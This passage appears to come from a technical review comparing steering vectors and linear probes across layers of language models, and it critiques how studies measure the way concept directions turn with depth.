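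Sinii and colleagues added steering vectors at different layers of Qwen and compared the average shift each one produced at the final layer. The vectors added before the last layer all produced similar shifts, with cosines of at least 0.75. These vectors thus seem to change the output in a similar way, though by different routes. The last layer's vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others, so it is the clearest case of a different mechanism.

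That vector mainly made Qwen more likely to begin its answer with "To". Appending "To" to the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the corresponding word was "Step", though the effect was weaker.

In another experiment, Sinii and colleagues moved a vector directly, adding the second-to-last layer's vector after the last layer instead of before it. In both models, its effect became similar to that of the last layer's own vector. In Qwen, this meant that accuracy fell from about 37 percent to roughly 29 percent. Coming from another layer evidently made little or no difference to the moved vector's effect. Accuracy fell because the last layer could no longer process the vector, which is the same kind of explanation that Panickssery and colleagues offered for layer 17.

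Normalisation can also weaken a vector. Vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen reached only about 21 percent accuracy, compared with 35.5 percent at layer 22 and 38.2 percent at layer 25. The normalisation at the input to layer 25 caused the drop, since a vector trained just after it recovered most of the lost accuracy. Any vector moved to layer 24 would probably do badly, whatever its direction.

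### Steering at three layers or at all of them

In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that steering at a few layers of Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, worked better than steering at every layer. One might expect the opposite if a concept's direction works throughout a model. They were trying to make the model write abstracts of scientific papers in the style of a particular author. To get a separate vector for each layer, they took three of the author's papers, subtracted the layer's average activation on a neutral abstract written by the model from its average activation on the real abstract, and averaged the three differences.

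A classifier then guessed which of 203 authors had written each new abstract. It was right for 31.0 percent of abstracts written without steering, because an abstract's topic also gives clues. When Popp and colleagues steered at layers 18 to 20, its accuracy rose only slightly, to 36.0 percent, and when they steered at all 36 layers, it fell to 2.5 percent. Its accuracy on the authors' real abstracts was 53.2 percent.

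This experiment tests the strength of steering much more than its direction, because every layer received its own vector and none was moved to another layer. Popp and colleagues suggest that the changes accumulated along the residual stream. At layers 18 to 20, the vectors were 13.4, 13.6 and 15.1 long, about a third of the length of the activations there. Their sum would be about half as long as a normal activation at layer 20 if they were all at right angles to one another, and 85 percent as long if they all pointed the same way.

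Adding vectors from many layers would oversteer the model more if their directions persisted across layers. The difference of means at layer 20 already includes what earlier layers contributed, so adding the vectors from layers 18, 19 and 20 counts some components three times. The sum of 36 equally long vectors is 36 times as long as one of them if they are parallel, but only six times as long if they are all at right angles to one another. The collapse at 36 layers is therefore not evidence that the layers use different directions.

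Steering at every layer can work if training sets the sizes and directions of the vectors together. Popp and colleagues also trained a network to predict an author's vectors from three abstracts. On the test set, its vectors gave 35.0 percent accuracy when applied at all 36 layers and 34.0 percent when applied at layers 18 to 20. Sinii and colleagues reached 42.9 percent accuracy in Qwen by training vectors for all layers jointly, more than with any single layer. Neither result isolates the effect of dose, because the directions differed too. Repeating the failed run with the same 36 vectors and a much smaller multiplier would be a better check.

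In Popp and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of vector, the predicted vectors at layers 18 to 20 had average cosines of −0.03 to −0.05 with the difference-of-means vectors, so they were almost perpendicular. Yet the two methods reached nearly the same accuracy on the test set, 35.0 and 34.5 percent. This is also relevant to the reasoning study. If perpendicular vectors can have similar effects at a single layer, a low cosine between layers does not prove that a concept works differently in each. But the gains over no steering amount to only seven or eight abstracts, and the predicted vectors acted at all 36 layers. They may also have made the text more like human writing in general, without capturing individual authors' styles.

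### What a clean transfer experiment would hold fixed

The most useful comparison is between two vectors of equal length added at the same layer, one built there and one moved from another layer. If layer 20's own vector and layer 13's vector both fail at layer 20, the layer is probably a poor place to steer. If only layer 13's vector fails, its direction no longer works at layer 20. This design avoids having to match steering strength across depths, but it should cover several lengths in case the two vectors work best at different ones.

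A random vector of the same length would show how much of the effect comes simply from disturbing the model. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) uses this control when steering emotions. In Raj's experiments, the behaviour vectors changed the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Therefore, even if moving a vector weakens its effect, the remaining effect could be informative.

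The texts and token positions used to build the vectors should also stay the same. Ye, Ran and colleagues (*Where Steering Signals Come From*, 2026) steered three models towards various topics, styles and behaviours. Vectors from the last token of a prompt succeeded 47.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 24.8 percent for vectors from the last token of a prompt followed by its answer. They also varied the source layer and the injection layer separately, but reported only the best combination for each condition, so their results can't be used to compare layer combinations.

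The noise ceiling should cover the vectors' effects as well as their cosine similarity. It would also help to compare effects on individual questions, because two vectors could have the same average effect while changing different answers. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 datasets and found that in several of them, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. Some of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, even though they had randomised the labels when building the vectors.

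Moving a vector to an earlier layer requires one more control, because the skip connection carries the vector forward to the layer where it was built. One could add the layer-13 vector at layer 8 and subtract it at layer 13, leaving only the response of the layers in between. If this still produced the behaviour, those layers must respond to the direction themselves. The same comparison could also test a version of the vector that a shared map has converted to the new layer's coordinates. If the converted vector worked as well as the layer's own vector and the unconverted one did not, the concept's direction would have changed in a way that the map captures.

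## Testing a preference probe on every layer of Gemma 3

Probes allow a fuller comparison of layers than steering vectors, because researchers can apply a probe to stored activations from any layer without rerunning the model. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted probes at 20 of Gemma 3 27B's 62 layers to predict how much the model prefers a task, then tested each probe at the other 19. Probes from about layer 26 onwards were largely interchangeable, but they had little in common with probes from early layers.

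### From choices to a probe

Gilg and colleagues showed the model two tasks at a time and had it choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks came from five public datasets and included real user requests, competition maths problems and harmful requests. The researchers then gave each task a number, its utility, so that the utilities together made the observed choices as likely as possible. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, gives the probability of choosing task A over task B as

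Φ(μ(A) − μ(B))

where μ is a task's utility and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the utilities are equal, the model chooses each task half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, it chooses A 84 percent of the time.

They gave the model each task on its own and recorded the activation h at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the task's utility from h, using ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus α times the squared length of the weight vector w. They used 4,000 tasks for fitting, 1,000 for choosing α and 1,000 for testing. At layer 32, the probe's predictions had a correlation of about 0.867 with the utilities of new tasks, and of 0.834 for topics left out of the training data.

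This probe seems to do more than distinguish kinds of task. It normally scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless tasks on the same topics. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, the probe scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points above the harmless ones. A probe fitted to the output of a separate text-embedding model did not show this reversal.

### Two families of directions

The correlation was already about 0.6 at layer 2. It rose smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, peaked at 0.825 at layer 32 and then declined slowly. No single layer stood out as the place where the preference direction appears.

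The probes' weight vectors fall into two loose groups by cosine similarity, one from layers 2 to 17 and the other from layers 29 to 59. Vectors from different groups are nearly perpendicular. Any two in the later group have a cosine of at least 0.5, and those from neighbouring layers reach 0.8 or more. Gilg and colleagues found the same groups when they fitted the probes at a nearby token that introduces the assistant's reply.

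Five versions of the layer 32 probe, each fitted with one dataset left out, give a rough noise ceiling. Their cosines with the original probe ranged from 0.705 to 0.959, so neighbouring late layers agree about as well as two versions of the probe at a single layer. A cosine of 0.5 is below all five values, which suggests that the direction turns within the late family. The comparison is approximate because leaving out a dataset changes the mix of tasks. Shared training data may also raise the cosines between layers, as with the Llama 2 steering vectors.

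To build the transfer matrix, Gilg and colleagues applied each probe to activations from other layers and correlated its scores with the utilities of new tasks. Probes from layer 26 onward did nearly as well on one another's layers as on their own. Early probes did poorly on late activations, and vice versa. They conclude that the preference vector is a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. That fairly describes the predictions over a little more than half the layers, but two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are still 60 degrees apart.

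Early probes failed at late layers, which suggests that later layers either shrank the early component or added other variation that obscured it. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), however, found that in models that make predictions from tables of data, probes transferred better from earlier to later layers than from later to earlier ones. This would be expected if layers add new features and preserve old ones.

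The early probes may also detect something other than preference, in which case their low cosines with the late probes would not show that one concept's direction had changed. Harmful requests have low utilities, for instance, so a probe could predict many utilities just by recognising harmful requests. The persona experiment tested the layer 32 probe, so it doesn't rule this out for layer 2. Marks and Tegmark's statements with "not" raised the same doubt about early truth directions, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. The reversal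 disappeared in the middle layers.

### Why cosine and transfer can disagree

Within Gemma's late block, probes transfer much better than some of their cosines suggest. The mismatch is greater among the probes that Gilg and colleagues fitted at layer 32 for seven personas, such as a mathematician and a slacker. Their cosines with one another averaged only 0.09 and never exceeded 0.31. Yet the probe fitted to one persona always predicted another persona's utilities better than the first persona's own utilities did. The probes' predictions correlated with the other personas' utilities at about 0.44 on average.

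One reason is that features are correlated. Suppose two coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95. A probe along (1, 0) and a probe along (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but their scores also have a correlation of 0.95, so either can stand in for the other. For any two probes u and v, the correlation between their scores is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is the Mahalanobis cosine, which gives more weight to dimensions along which the activations vary.

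*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used the Mahalanobis cosine to compare truth probes in Llama 3.3 70B. The activations have 8,192 coordinates but effectively varied in fewer than 100 dimensions. Differences between probes in the remaining dimensions can change the ordinary cosine considerably without affecting the probes' scores. Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted how well a probe transferred with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. For deception probes, *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports an R² of 0.82 for the Mahalanobis cosine and 0.19 for the ordinary cosine.

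*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) explains the close fit using s, the ratio of separation to spread from the earlier French example. For two equally common classes with normally distributed scores, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2). The Mahalanobis cosine with the best probe is about s/√(4 + s²) when that probe separates the classes very well. Both curves rise steeply and then flatten, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. With s = 4, the AUROC is 0.998 and the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.89; with s = 1.31, they are 0.82 and 0.55. The fit is worse if the reference is a difference of means, because that is often far from the best probe. These studies compared probes within a layer, but the same measure would suit transfer between layers, with Σ taken from the layer where the probe is applied.

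A probe can also transfer poorly despite a high cosine. Suppose the first coordinate is the utility, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second is an unrelated feature with a standard deviation of 10. The probe (0.95, 0.31) has a cosine of 0.95 with the ideal probe (1, 0), but the unrelated feature dominates its scores, so their correlation with the utility is only 0.29.

Regularisation matters because it selects among probes that predict equally well. If two coordinates both equal the utility, then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all predict it perfectly. Ridge regression with a small penalty selects (0.5, 0.5), the shortest vector that does so. With almost no penalty, slight noise could move the probe towards (1, 0) at one layer and (0, 1) at the next, even though nothing important in the model had changed. In Gemma, multiplying the penalty strength α by more than 20 hardly affected predictions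 at layer 32, where three values of α gave correlations of 0.865, 0.870 and 0.862. A fixed α also has less influence at later layers, where activations are typically longer, because doubling every activation halves the weights needed for the same predictions and so cuts the penalty to a quarter.

Probe weights also depend on the other signals a probe has to cancel, like formality in the French example. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* addresses the same problem in brain recordings by multiplying the decoder's weights by the covariance of the data, which recovers the pattern of activity that accompanies the signal. For a lightly regularised preference probe, this product, Σw, would be roughly the covariance of each coordinate with utility, the counterpart of a difference of means. Comparing Σw between layers would help show whether the preference signal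 had changed direction or only the weights that best read it had changed.

A single layer can have several directions that predict preferences. Gilg and colleagues removed the layer 32 probe's direction from the activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this. The new probes predicted preferences on familiar topics almost as well as the original but failed on new topics. The probes from two layers could therefore have a low cosine similarity if each was fitted to a different one of these directions.

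The transfer matrix measures correlation, which ignores offset and scale, much as the readout test allows a new threshold. If three tasks have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, a probe that scores them 12, 14 and 16 correlates perfectly with the utilities, even though its scores are far too high.

### Sudoku, word order and numbers

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) show how much this choice of score can matter. They trained an 8-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles and fitted 243 probes, each detecting whether a particular digit was present in a particular row, column or box. When they applied these probes at later steps of a solution, accuracy fell towards zero but the AUROC stayed at 1.0 in the middle layers, because only the best threshold had moved as the grid filled up.

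Kniazev and Fijalkow's matrix of training and test layers has a sharp boundary at layer 4. Probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, while those from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly throughout the middle layers. This looks like Gemma's late block, but they scored the matrix by accuracy with the original thresholds, and counted a digit as correct only if all 27 of its probes were right. They conclude that the early layers do not yet represent these facts, so the boundary probably marks where the concept appears and is little evidence that its direction changed.

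In Greek, the verb can come before or after its subject without changing who did what. Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, compared the two orders in a 32-layer Greek version of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained at layers 5 to 19 worked at many other layers in that range, but transfer to and from later layers was weaker. A single probe trained on layers 20 to 31 together scored below chance at early layers. The probes' weights changed sign around layer 22.

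Zacharopoulos and colleagues interpret this as later layers recoding sentences towards the more common subject-first order. They emphasise that the late probe, when applied to early layers, labelled 99.3 percent of verb-first sentences as subject-first. But it gave 98.0 percent of subject-first sentences the same label, so a shifted threshold alone could explain both figures. The below-chance AUROC is better evidence, because shifting a threshold cannot reverse a ranking. Still, the probes received only the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the activations for each sentence and layer. A reversed weight on the variance, for example, doesn't mean that a direction in the residual stream has reversed.

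Some concepts don't have separate early and late blocks. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read a number's value from its activation in Llama 3.2 1B. A probe trained on one layer worked well at nearly all the others, but not at the first and last. In six models, probes trained on all layers but one were close to 100 percent accurate at the held-out layer when it was an intermediate one. The number probes may transfer from so early on because a number's value is already available from its own token, whereas a preference or the state of a Sudoku grid takes several layers to compute.

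### Reading at layer 32, steering at layer 23

Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma's choices by adding the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. They used each layer's own probe and set the steering strength to 5 percent of the average activation length. The effect was strongest at layer 23, nine layers before the best layer for reading preferences. At layer 23, changing the strength from −6 to +6 percent raised the probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.01 to 0.99. Steering along a random direction had no effect.

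This may be because the probes read the end-of-turn token, while steering acted on the tasks' own tokens. To find out when the end-of-turn token influences the choice, the researchers ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied that token's activation from one run into the other. If the model then switched to the other task, the copied activation must have carried information about the choice.

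| Test in Gemma 3 27B | Where it acts | Most effective layers |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with each layer's own probe | Task tokens | 17–26, peak at 23 |
| Copying an activation from the reversed order | End-of-turn token | 28–34 |
| Predicting utilities with a probe | End-of-turn token | 26–35, peak at 32 |

Copying had almost no effect up to layer 24 and again at layer 35. The model seems to evaluate the tasks at their own tokens, move the result to the end-of-turn token in the mid-20s, and finish using it by layer 35. If so, steering the task tokens at layer 32 would come too late, but a probe at the end-of-turn token could still read the result long after the model has used it. This could explain the gap without any change in the preference direction, though Gilg and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

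The direction may contribute too, because layer 23 lies between the two families. The earlier report steered with a probe from layer 31 and shifted choices by only about 17 percent, even though it used pairs on which the model was undecided. But it also fitted the probe at a different token, so the layer may not be the cause. Steering at layer 23 with the layer 32 vector, at the same dose as layer 23's own vector, would test whether the direction matters.

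The gap has little to do with how well a probe can read preferences at layer 23. Gilg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.874 for the probe at the steered layer, which must come from a different evaluation because it exceeds the peak in their comparison across depths. A probe that reads preferences accurately also may not steer choices well. In Qwen 3.5 122B, a probe reached a correlation of 0.946, but steering with it changed the probability of a choice by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The Qwen result comes from a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks.

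The model doesn't depend on this one direction either. When the researchers removed it from every token, 98 to 99 percent of Gemma's choices stayed the same, even at layer 23. Other directions apparently carry enough information for the choice. Truth directions show a similar gap between how well a direction reads a concept and how well it steers the model. In Llama 3.3 70B, Ying and colleagues found that steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers. Steering along the direction that generalised across all kinds slightly reduced performance.

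## Measuring how 17 concept directions turn in 29 models

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) applied the angle test to 17 concepts in 29 models, ranging from Pythia-70M (6 layers) to Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers). Most concepts' directions turned a long way. In August, after correcting the comparisons behind them, Henry withdrew two other claims from the paper's first version, published in May 2026. One was that the directions, after turning, stayed settled for the rest of the network. The other was that probing them after they settled gave an advantage that depth alone could not explain.

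The concepts include negation, sentiment, sarcasm, deception and urgency. Fourteen language models wrote pairs of paragraphs on the same topic, one expressing the concept and one not, and Henry used about 250 pairs per concept. The direction at each layer is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token. People rated a sample of the pairs, and three concepts did poorly. For example, many texts meant to lack moral valence were morally bad instead of neutral, so the moral valence direction mainly separates good from bad.

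### Cutting a model's depth into segments

Henry first measures how far apart the two groups of texts are at each layer. The separation score is

S(l) = |D(l)| / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

where |D(l)| is the length of the unscaled difference of means, and tr Σ₊ and tr Σ₋ are the variances within the two groups, each summed over all coordinates. In the earlier example of four French and English activations, |D| is 4 and each group has a variance of 1 in both coordinates, so S = 4/√2 = 2.83.

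The ratio u·D/σ counts only the variation along the concept's direction, but S counts variation in every direction. If a later layer added 14 unrelated coordinates with a variance of 1 each, S would fall from 2.83 to 1, but a probe along (1, 0) would separate the languages just as well. For this reason, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) warns that two layers with the same score can differ in how separable the texts are.

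Henry then finds the peaks of S across the layers and cuts the model at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks. Henry calls each segment a "Concept Allocation Zone" and the list of a concept's directions within it a "Geometric Evolution Map". Henry ignores very small peaks and merges two segments if the dip between them is shallower than 3 percent of the curve's maximum. Together, the segments cover the whole model. A concept has 2.21 segments per model on average. For instance, the score for the order of events in time peaks at layers 4 and 12 of the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B, which gives two segments, while causation in GPT-2 XL has a single segment spanning all 48 layers.

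The entry-exit cosine is the absolute cosine between the concept's directions at the first and last layers of a segment. Suppose a model has layers 0 to 11 and S peaks at layers 2 and 7, with a low point between them at layer 4. The segments are then layers 0–4 and 5–11. If the direction turns 15 degrees per layer in a single plane, it turns 60 degrees in the first segment and 90 degrees in the second. The cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their average is 0.25. The table shows this average for the same model with different numbers of segments.

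| Segments | Degrees turned in each | Entry-exit cosines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4, 5–11 | 60, 90 | 0.50, 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0–4, 5–8, 9–11 | 60, 45, 30 | 0.50, 0.71, 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 0–11 | 165 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Adding a dip in S that splits the second segment raises the average from 0.25 to 0.69, even though the direction turns exactly as before. The same dependence on segment length appears in Henry's data, where segments with more layers tended to have lower cosines (correlation −0.53).

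With a single segment, the true cosine is −0.97, so the direction has almost reversed, but without the minus sign it looks almost unchanged. Henry drops the sign because opposite vectors lie on the same line. But the sign of a difference of means matters, because after a reversal a probe built on the original direction would rank the texts backwards, as the truth probes did with negated statements. If any directions in Henry's data reversed, they are less stable than the cosines suggest.

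### An average turn of 73 degrees

Over all 493 combinations of concept and model, the entry-exit cosine averaged 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. It was below 0.5 in 91.5 percent of combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4 percent. These figures weight every combination equally. Weighting every segment equally instead gives an average of 0.342.

The models' average cosines ranged from 0.103 for GPT-2 to 0.489 for Qwen2.5-3B, with no clear relation to model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average rose with size up to 3 billion parameters and then fell to 0.326 at 14 billion.

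The largest turn between two neighbouring layers is a measure that depends less on where the segments begin and end. For this turn, 1 minus the cosine averaged 0.380, so the cosine was about 0.62 and the angle about 52 degrees. Apparently, a good deal of the change can happen from one layer to the next.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* gives an independent comparison without segments. In four models of 28 to 34 layers, the absolute cosine between versions of the same steering direction was about 0.5 when they were two layers apart and near chance when they were eight apart. One direction, built with risk-related personas, still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 between versions 14 to 16 layers apart. How fast a direction turns therefore depends partly on how researchers build it.

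### Noisier directions at the start of a segment

To check how much of the turn could be sampling noise, Henry split each concept's pairs in half and compared the two resulting directions. In seven models from six families, this noise ceiling averaged 0.970, far above 0.285. But Henry measured it at the layer where S peaks, where the estimate is most reliable. A segment starts at the first layer or just after a dip in S, where the difference of means is usually smaller relative to the variation among texts, so the same amount of noise changes its direction more.

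A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each estimate is the true difference of means D plus a noise vector e. In thousands of dimensions, the noise is nearly always at right angles to D and to the noise in an independent estimate. The noise ceiling at a layer is then

C = |D|² / (|D|² + |e|²)

If a concept has the same direction at two layers with ceilings C₁ and C₂, the expected cosine between its estimated directions is √(C₁C₂). With a ceiling of 0.970 at the exit and 0.5 at the entry, the expected cosine is 0.70. A measured cosine of 0.70 would not be evidence of drift, even though it is far below 0.970.

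Noise alone could produce Henry's average of 0.285 only if the ceiling at the entry layer were about 0.08. The separation score S gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. Averaging n texts per group leaves noise with a squared length of about 2/n times the within-group variance, so the ceiling is roughly 1/(1 + 2/(nS²)). With 250 texts per group, it is 0.97 for S = 0.5 and 0.56 for S = 0.1. It falls to 0.08 only if the true S is about 0.03, which would mean the concept is almost absent.

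This is unlikely for segments that start between two peaks, but it is plausible at the first layer, where the last token's activation may hold almost no information about whether a paragraph is sarcastic. Of the study's 1,091 segments, 493 start at the first layer. A low cosine in such a segment may mean only that the concept first acquired a direction there, rather than that an existing direction turned. Noise could therefore explain a good part of the result, but probably not all of it. Henry acknowledges the problem and notes that the stored data would be enough to measure the ceiling at entry layers, but did not measure it.

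The model assumes that the noise at the two layers is independent. But Henry used the same texts at every layer, and sharing texts can raise the cosines, as with the Llama 2 steering vectors.

Noise also makes it harder to compare models. In Gemma 2 2B, the ceiling was only 0.760 even at the peak layer, because this model spreads the difference within each pair of texts over many more dimensions. Henry estimates that Gemma would need about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 to give an equally stable direction. Gemma's average entry-exit cosine was 0.372. If its entry and exit estimates are about as noisy as those at the peak, dividing by the ceiling corrects the cosine to 0.49, which is as high as the uncorrected figure for Qwen2.5-3B, the most stable model in the study.

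### One turning direction or several

Henry estimates the direction separately at each layer and does not track components of the stream between layers, so the cosines cannot distinguish adding a new component from replacing an old one. They also cannot show whether a concept has one direction that turns or several directions that separate the same texts for different reasons. For example, the credibility direction might separate texts by words such as "reliable" in earlier layers and by context in later ones.

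Henry examined 34 cases in which a concept had several peaks. The average cosine between the shallow and deep peaks' directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts, compared with about 0.02 for random vectors. At both peaks, the direction's cosine with the embeddings of words associated with the concept was only about 0.02, although a shallow direction that reflected individual words should be closer to them. This doesn't rule out an early direction based on words, because the first layers may already have transformed the embeddings.

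The May version described an abrupt change of encoding between the peaks. Henry withdrew this claim after a later check showed that large turns do not reliably coincide with the low points of the separation score S. The segment boundaries therefore show where S dips, but not where the direction changes.

The difference of means may also represent some concepts poorly. Henry compared it with logistic regression on new texts in six models. The average AUROC was 0.965 for the difference of means and 0.998 for logistic regression. Most of the gap came from a few concepts, including causation, authorization and the severity of a threat. For these concepts, the difference of means could turn even if the direction that best distinguishes the concept did not.

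### One layer past the boundary

The method determines where a segment ends from the separation score alone and does not check that the direction has stopped turning. The May version said a segment ended where the direction's rate of turning fell below a threshold, but the code contained no such threshold.

Henry tested whether the direction had settled by comparing it at a segment's last layer with the direction at the next layer, the "handoff layer". The May version reported an average cosine of 0.942. But the last segment ends at the model's final layer, so for 493 of the 1,091 segments Henry compared the final layer's direction with itself, which always gives a cosine of 1. Without these cases, the average is 0.828, and only about half of the cosines exceed 0.85.

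A cosine of 0.828 means the direction turns 34 degrees in one step. If every later layer turned it by the same angle into a new dimension, the cosine would fall to 0.15 after ten layers. The directions may turn more slowly after the first step, but Henry did not measure this. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that a direction persists to the output, and Henry withdrew that claim.

### Removing the direction

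Henry also tested whether the later layers depend on the direction at the end of a segment. For a unit vector u, the operation

h′ = h − (h · u)u

removes an activation's component along u. Henry applied it at the handoff layer, let the model finish, and measured S at the final layer. Removing the concept's direction reduced the separation by 66.3 percent on average, compared with 0.07 percent for random directions. In all 472 combinations tested, the concept's direction had a larger effect than each of ten random ones. Henry left out another 21 combinations, mostly from the two smallest GPT-2 models, in which removing the direction had not reduced the separation at all.

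The comparison with random directions is an easy test to pass, because nearly any direction related to the concept would do better than a random one. On average, a random direction accounts for only 1/d of a vector's squared length, or 0.05 percent in 2,048 dimensions, so removing it changes almost nothing. The May version used the ratio of the concept direction's effect to a random direction's effect to measure how specific the concept direction was. Henry withdrew that measure because the ratio roughly doubles whenever the number of dimensions doubles.

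The experiment is also partly circular. S depends on the difference of means, and the removed vector is close to that difference at the layer where Henry removes it, so S must drop there. The useful finding is that the later layers do not fully restore the separation. Henry did not measure on a large scale how removal changes the model's text, and the experiment does not test whether the direction from the start of a segment would still work at its end.

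### Matching the depth

If a direction settles only at the end of a segment, probing there might be better than probing at the peak of S, where the direction could still be turning. Henry compared removing the direction at every segment's handoff layer with removing it at every segment's peak. Removal at the handoff layers reduced the final separation more in 341 of 493 combinations, or 69.2 percent.

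But the handoff layer is nearly always deeper than the peak, so removing the direction there leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the separation. The depth-matched control therefore compares each handoff layer with another layer at almost the same depth, chosen without regard to where the segment ends. In the May version, the handoff layers outperformed the control in 88.0 percent of combinations. However, Henry had removed the direction at an average of 2.57 handoff layers but only one control layer, which was shallower than most of the handoff layers.

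When each handoff layer was compared with one control layer, the handoff layers did better in only 263 of 493 concept-model pairs, or 53.3 percent, which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456 in a test across the 29 models). Leaving out the four models with known measurement problems raised the figure to 61.2 percent. Henry tried eight combinations of excluded models and statistical tests, and only one gave a significant result. Henry concludes that the advantage over the peak comes largely from depth.

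The control is an imperfect test of whether a direction has settled. The control layer is usually right next to the handoff layer, and for all segments but the last it lies beyond the segment's end. If the direction had settled, it should be about the same at both layers, so neither should do better. The handoff layers may also be at a slight disadvantage, because Henry removes a direction estimated one layer earlier at those layers but uses each control layer's own direction.

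A separate experiment supports Henry's conclusion more directly. In six models, Henry used each layer's difference of means to classify new texts at that same layer, so deeper layers had no advantage from being closer to the point of measurement. The AUROC at the handoff layer and at the peak differed by only 0.0055, within the margin of error, so the concept was no easier to detect once its direction had settled.

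### Arbitrary groups of texts

Henry compared the concept directions with random directions, and in 13 models also compared the handoff layers with randomly chosen layers. The handoff layers reduced the separation more than random layers in 76.5 percent of cases, but in three models they reduced it less in most cases. Neither comparison shows whether the turning is related to the concepts. To test this, one could split the same paragraphs into two arbitrary groups, compute the difference of their means at every layer, and measure how far it turns over the same segments. If it turned as far as the concept directions, the entry-exit cosine would mostly measure how the residual stream as a whole changes. Henry's study has no such control, but *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) includes one for mathematical concepts and found that the directions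 between arbitrary groups drift just as much.

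## Following 201 mathematical concepts across layers

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, published in November 2026, Silvère Gangloff built directions for mathematical concepts and for random groups of texts, and found that the two kinds turned equally fast from layer to layer. But the relations among the concepts hardly changed, and a single rotation predicted much of how their directions turned.

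### The concept bank

The bank holds 201 concepts, and individual experiments use subsets of it. About half are structures such as groups, trees and metric spaces. The rest include proof techniques such as induction, particular objects such as the integers, and nine theorems. For each concept, Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 90 short texts meant to use the concept without naming it, but 38 percent of the texts named it. A judge model removed texts that did not really use the concept, which left 35 to 90 for each.

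Gangloff ran these texts through four models. Three are reasoning models from DeepSeek: R1-Qwen-7B (28 layers), R1-Qwen-32B (64 layers) and R1-Llama-8B. The fourth, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Qwen-7B. A concept's vector at a layer is

v(c) = μ(c) − μ̄

where μ(c) is the mean activation at the last token of the concept's texts, and μ̄ is the average of these means over all concepts. Subtracting μ̄ is called centring. When Gangloff subtracted the mean of a single set of comparison texts instead, the vectors of different concepts had an average cosine of 0.68 to 0.84 with one another, because they shared a large common component. Centring brought the average to about zero. This matters for comparisons between layers, since a large shared component would make all the concepts seem to move together.

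The vectors are fairly weak classifiers. Their AUROC for telling a concept's texts from all the others is at chance on the input embeddings, rises over the first quarter of the layers, and then stays between 0.72 and 0.79 up to the second-to-last layer. A simple measure based on the words in the texts reaches 0.98. No layer within the plateau is reliably the best. On R1-Qwen-32B, layer 24 came first for 10 of 30 random halves of the texts and layer 60 for the other 20.

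### Random groups of texts

A concept's vectors at neighbouring layers had a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity decayed over about 10 to 11 layers. The vector therefore turned 26 to 28 degrees per layer, close to the 29 degrees that Oskin measured in much smaller models.

For comparison, Gangloff built 20 pseudo-concepts, each from 90 texts drawn at random from the whole collection. The texts in each group share no concept, so the group's centred vector reflects only which texts were drawn. These vectors drifted at the same rate as the vectors for real concepts. Gangloff concludes that the drift is a property of the residual stream and not of the concepts.

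If the control's cosine of 0.89 per layer held steady, a direction's cosine with its starting direction would fall to 0.285, Henry's average across 29 models, after about 11 layers. This doesn't show that arbitrary groups would have turned as far in Henry's models, because the models and texts were different, but it makes that a serious possibility. A cosine of 0.89 between neighbouring layers is also no evidence that a model preserves a concept, because a vector that represents no concept reaches it too.

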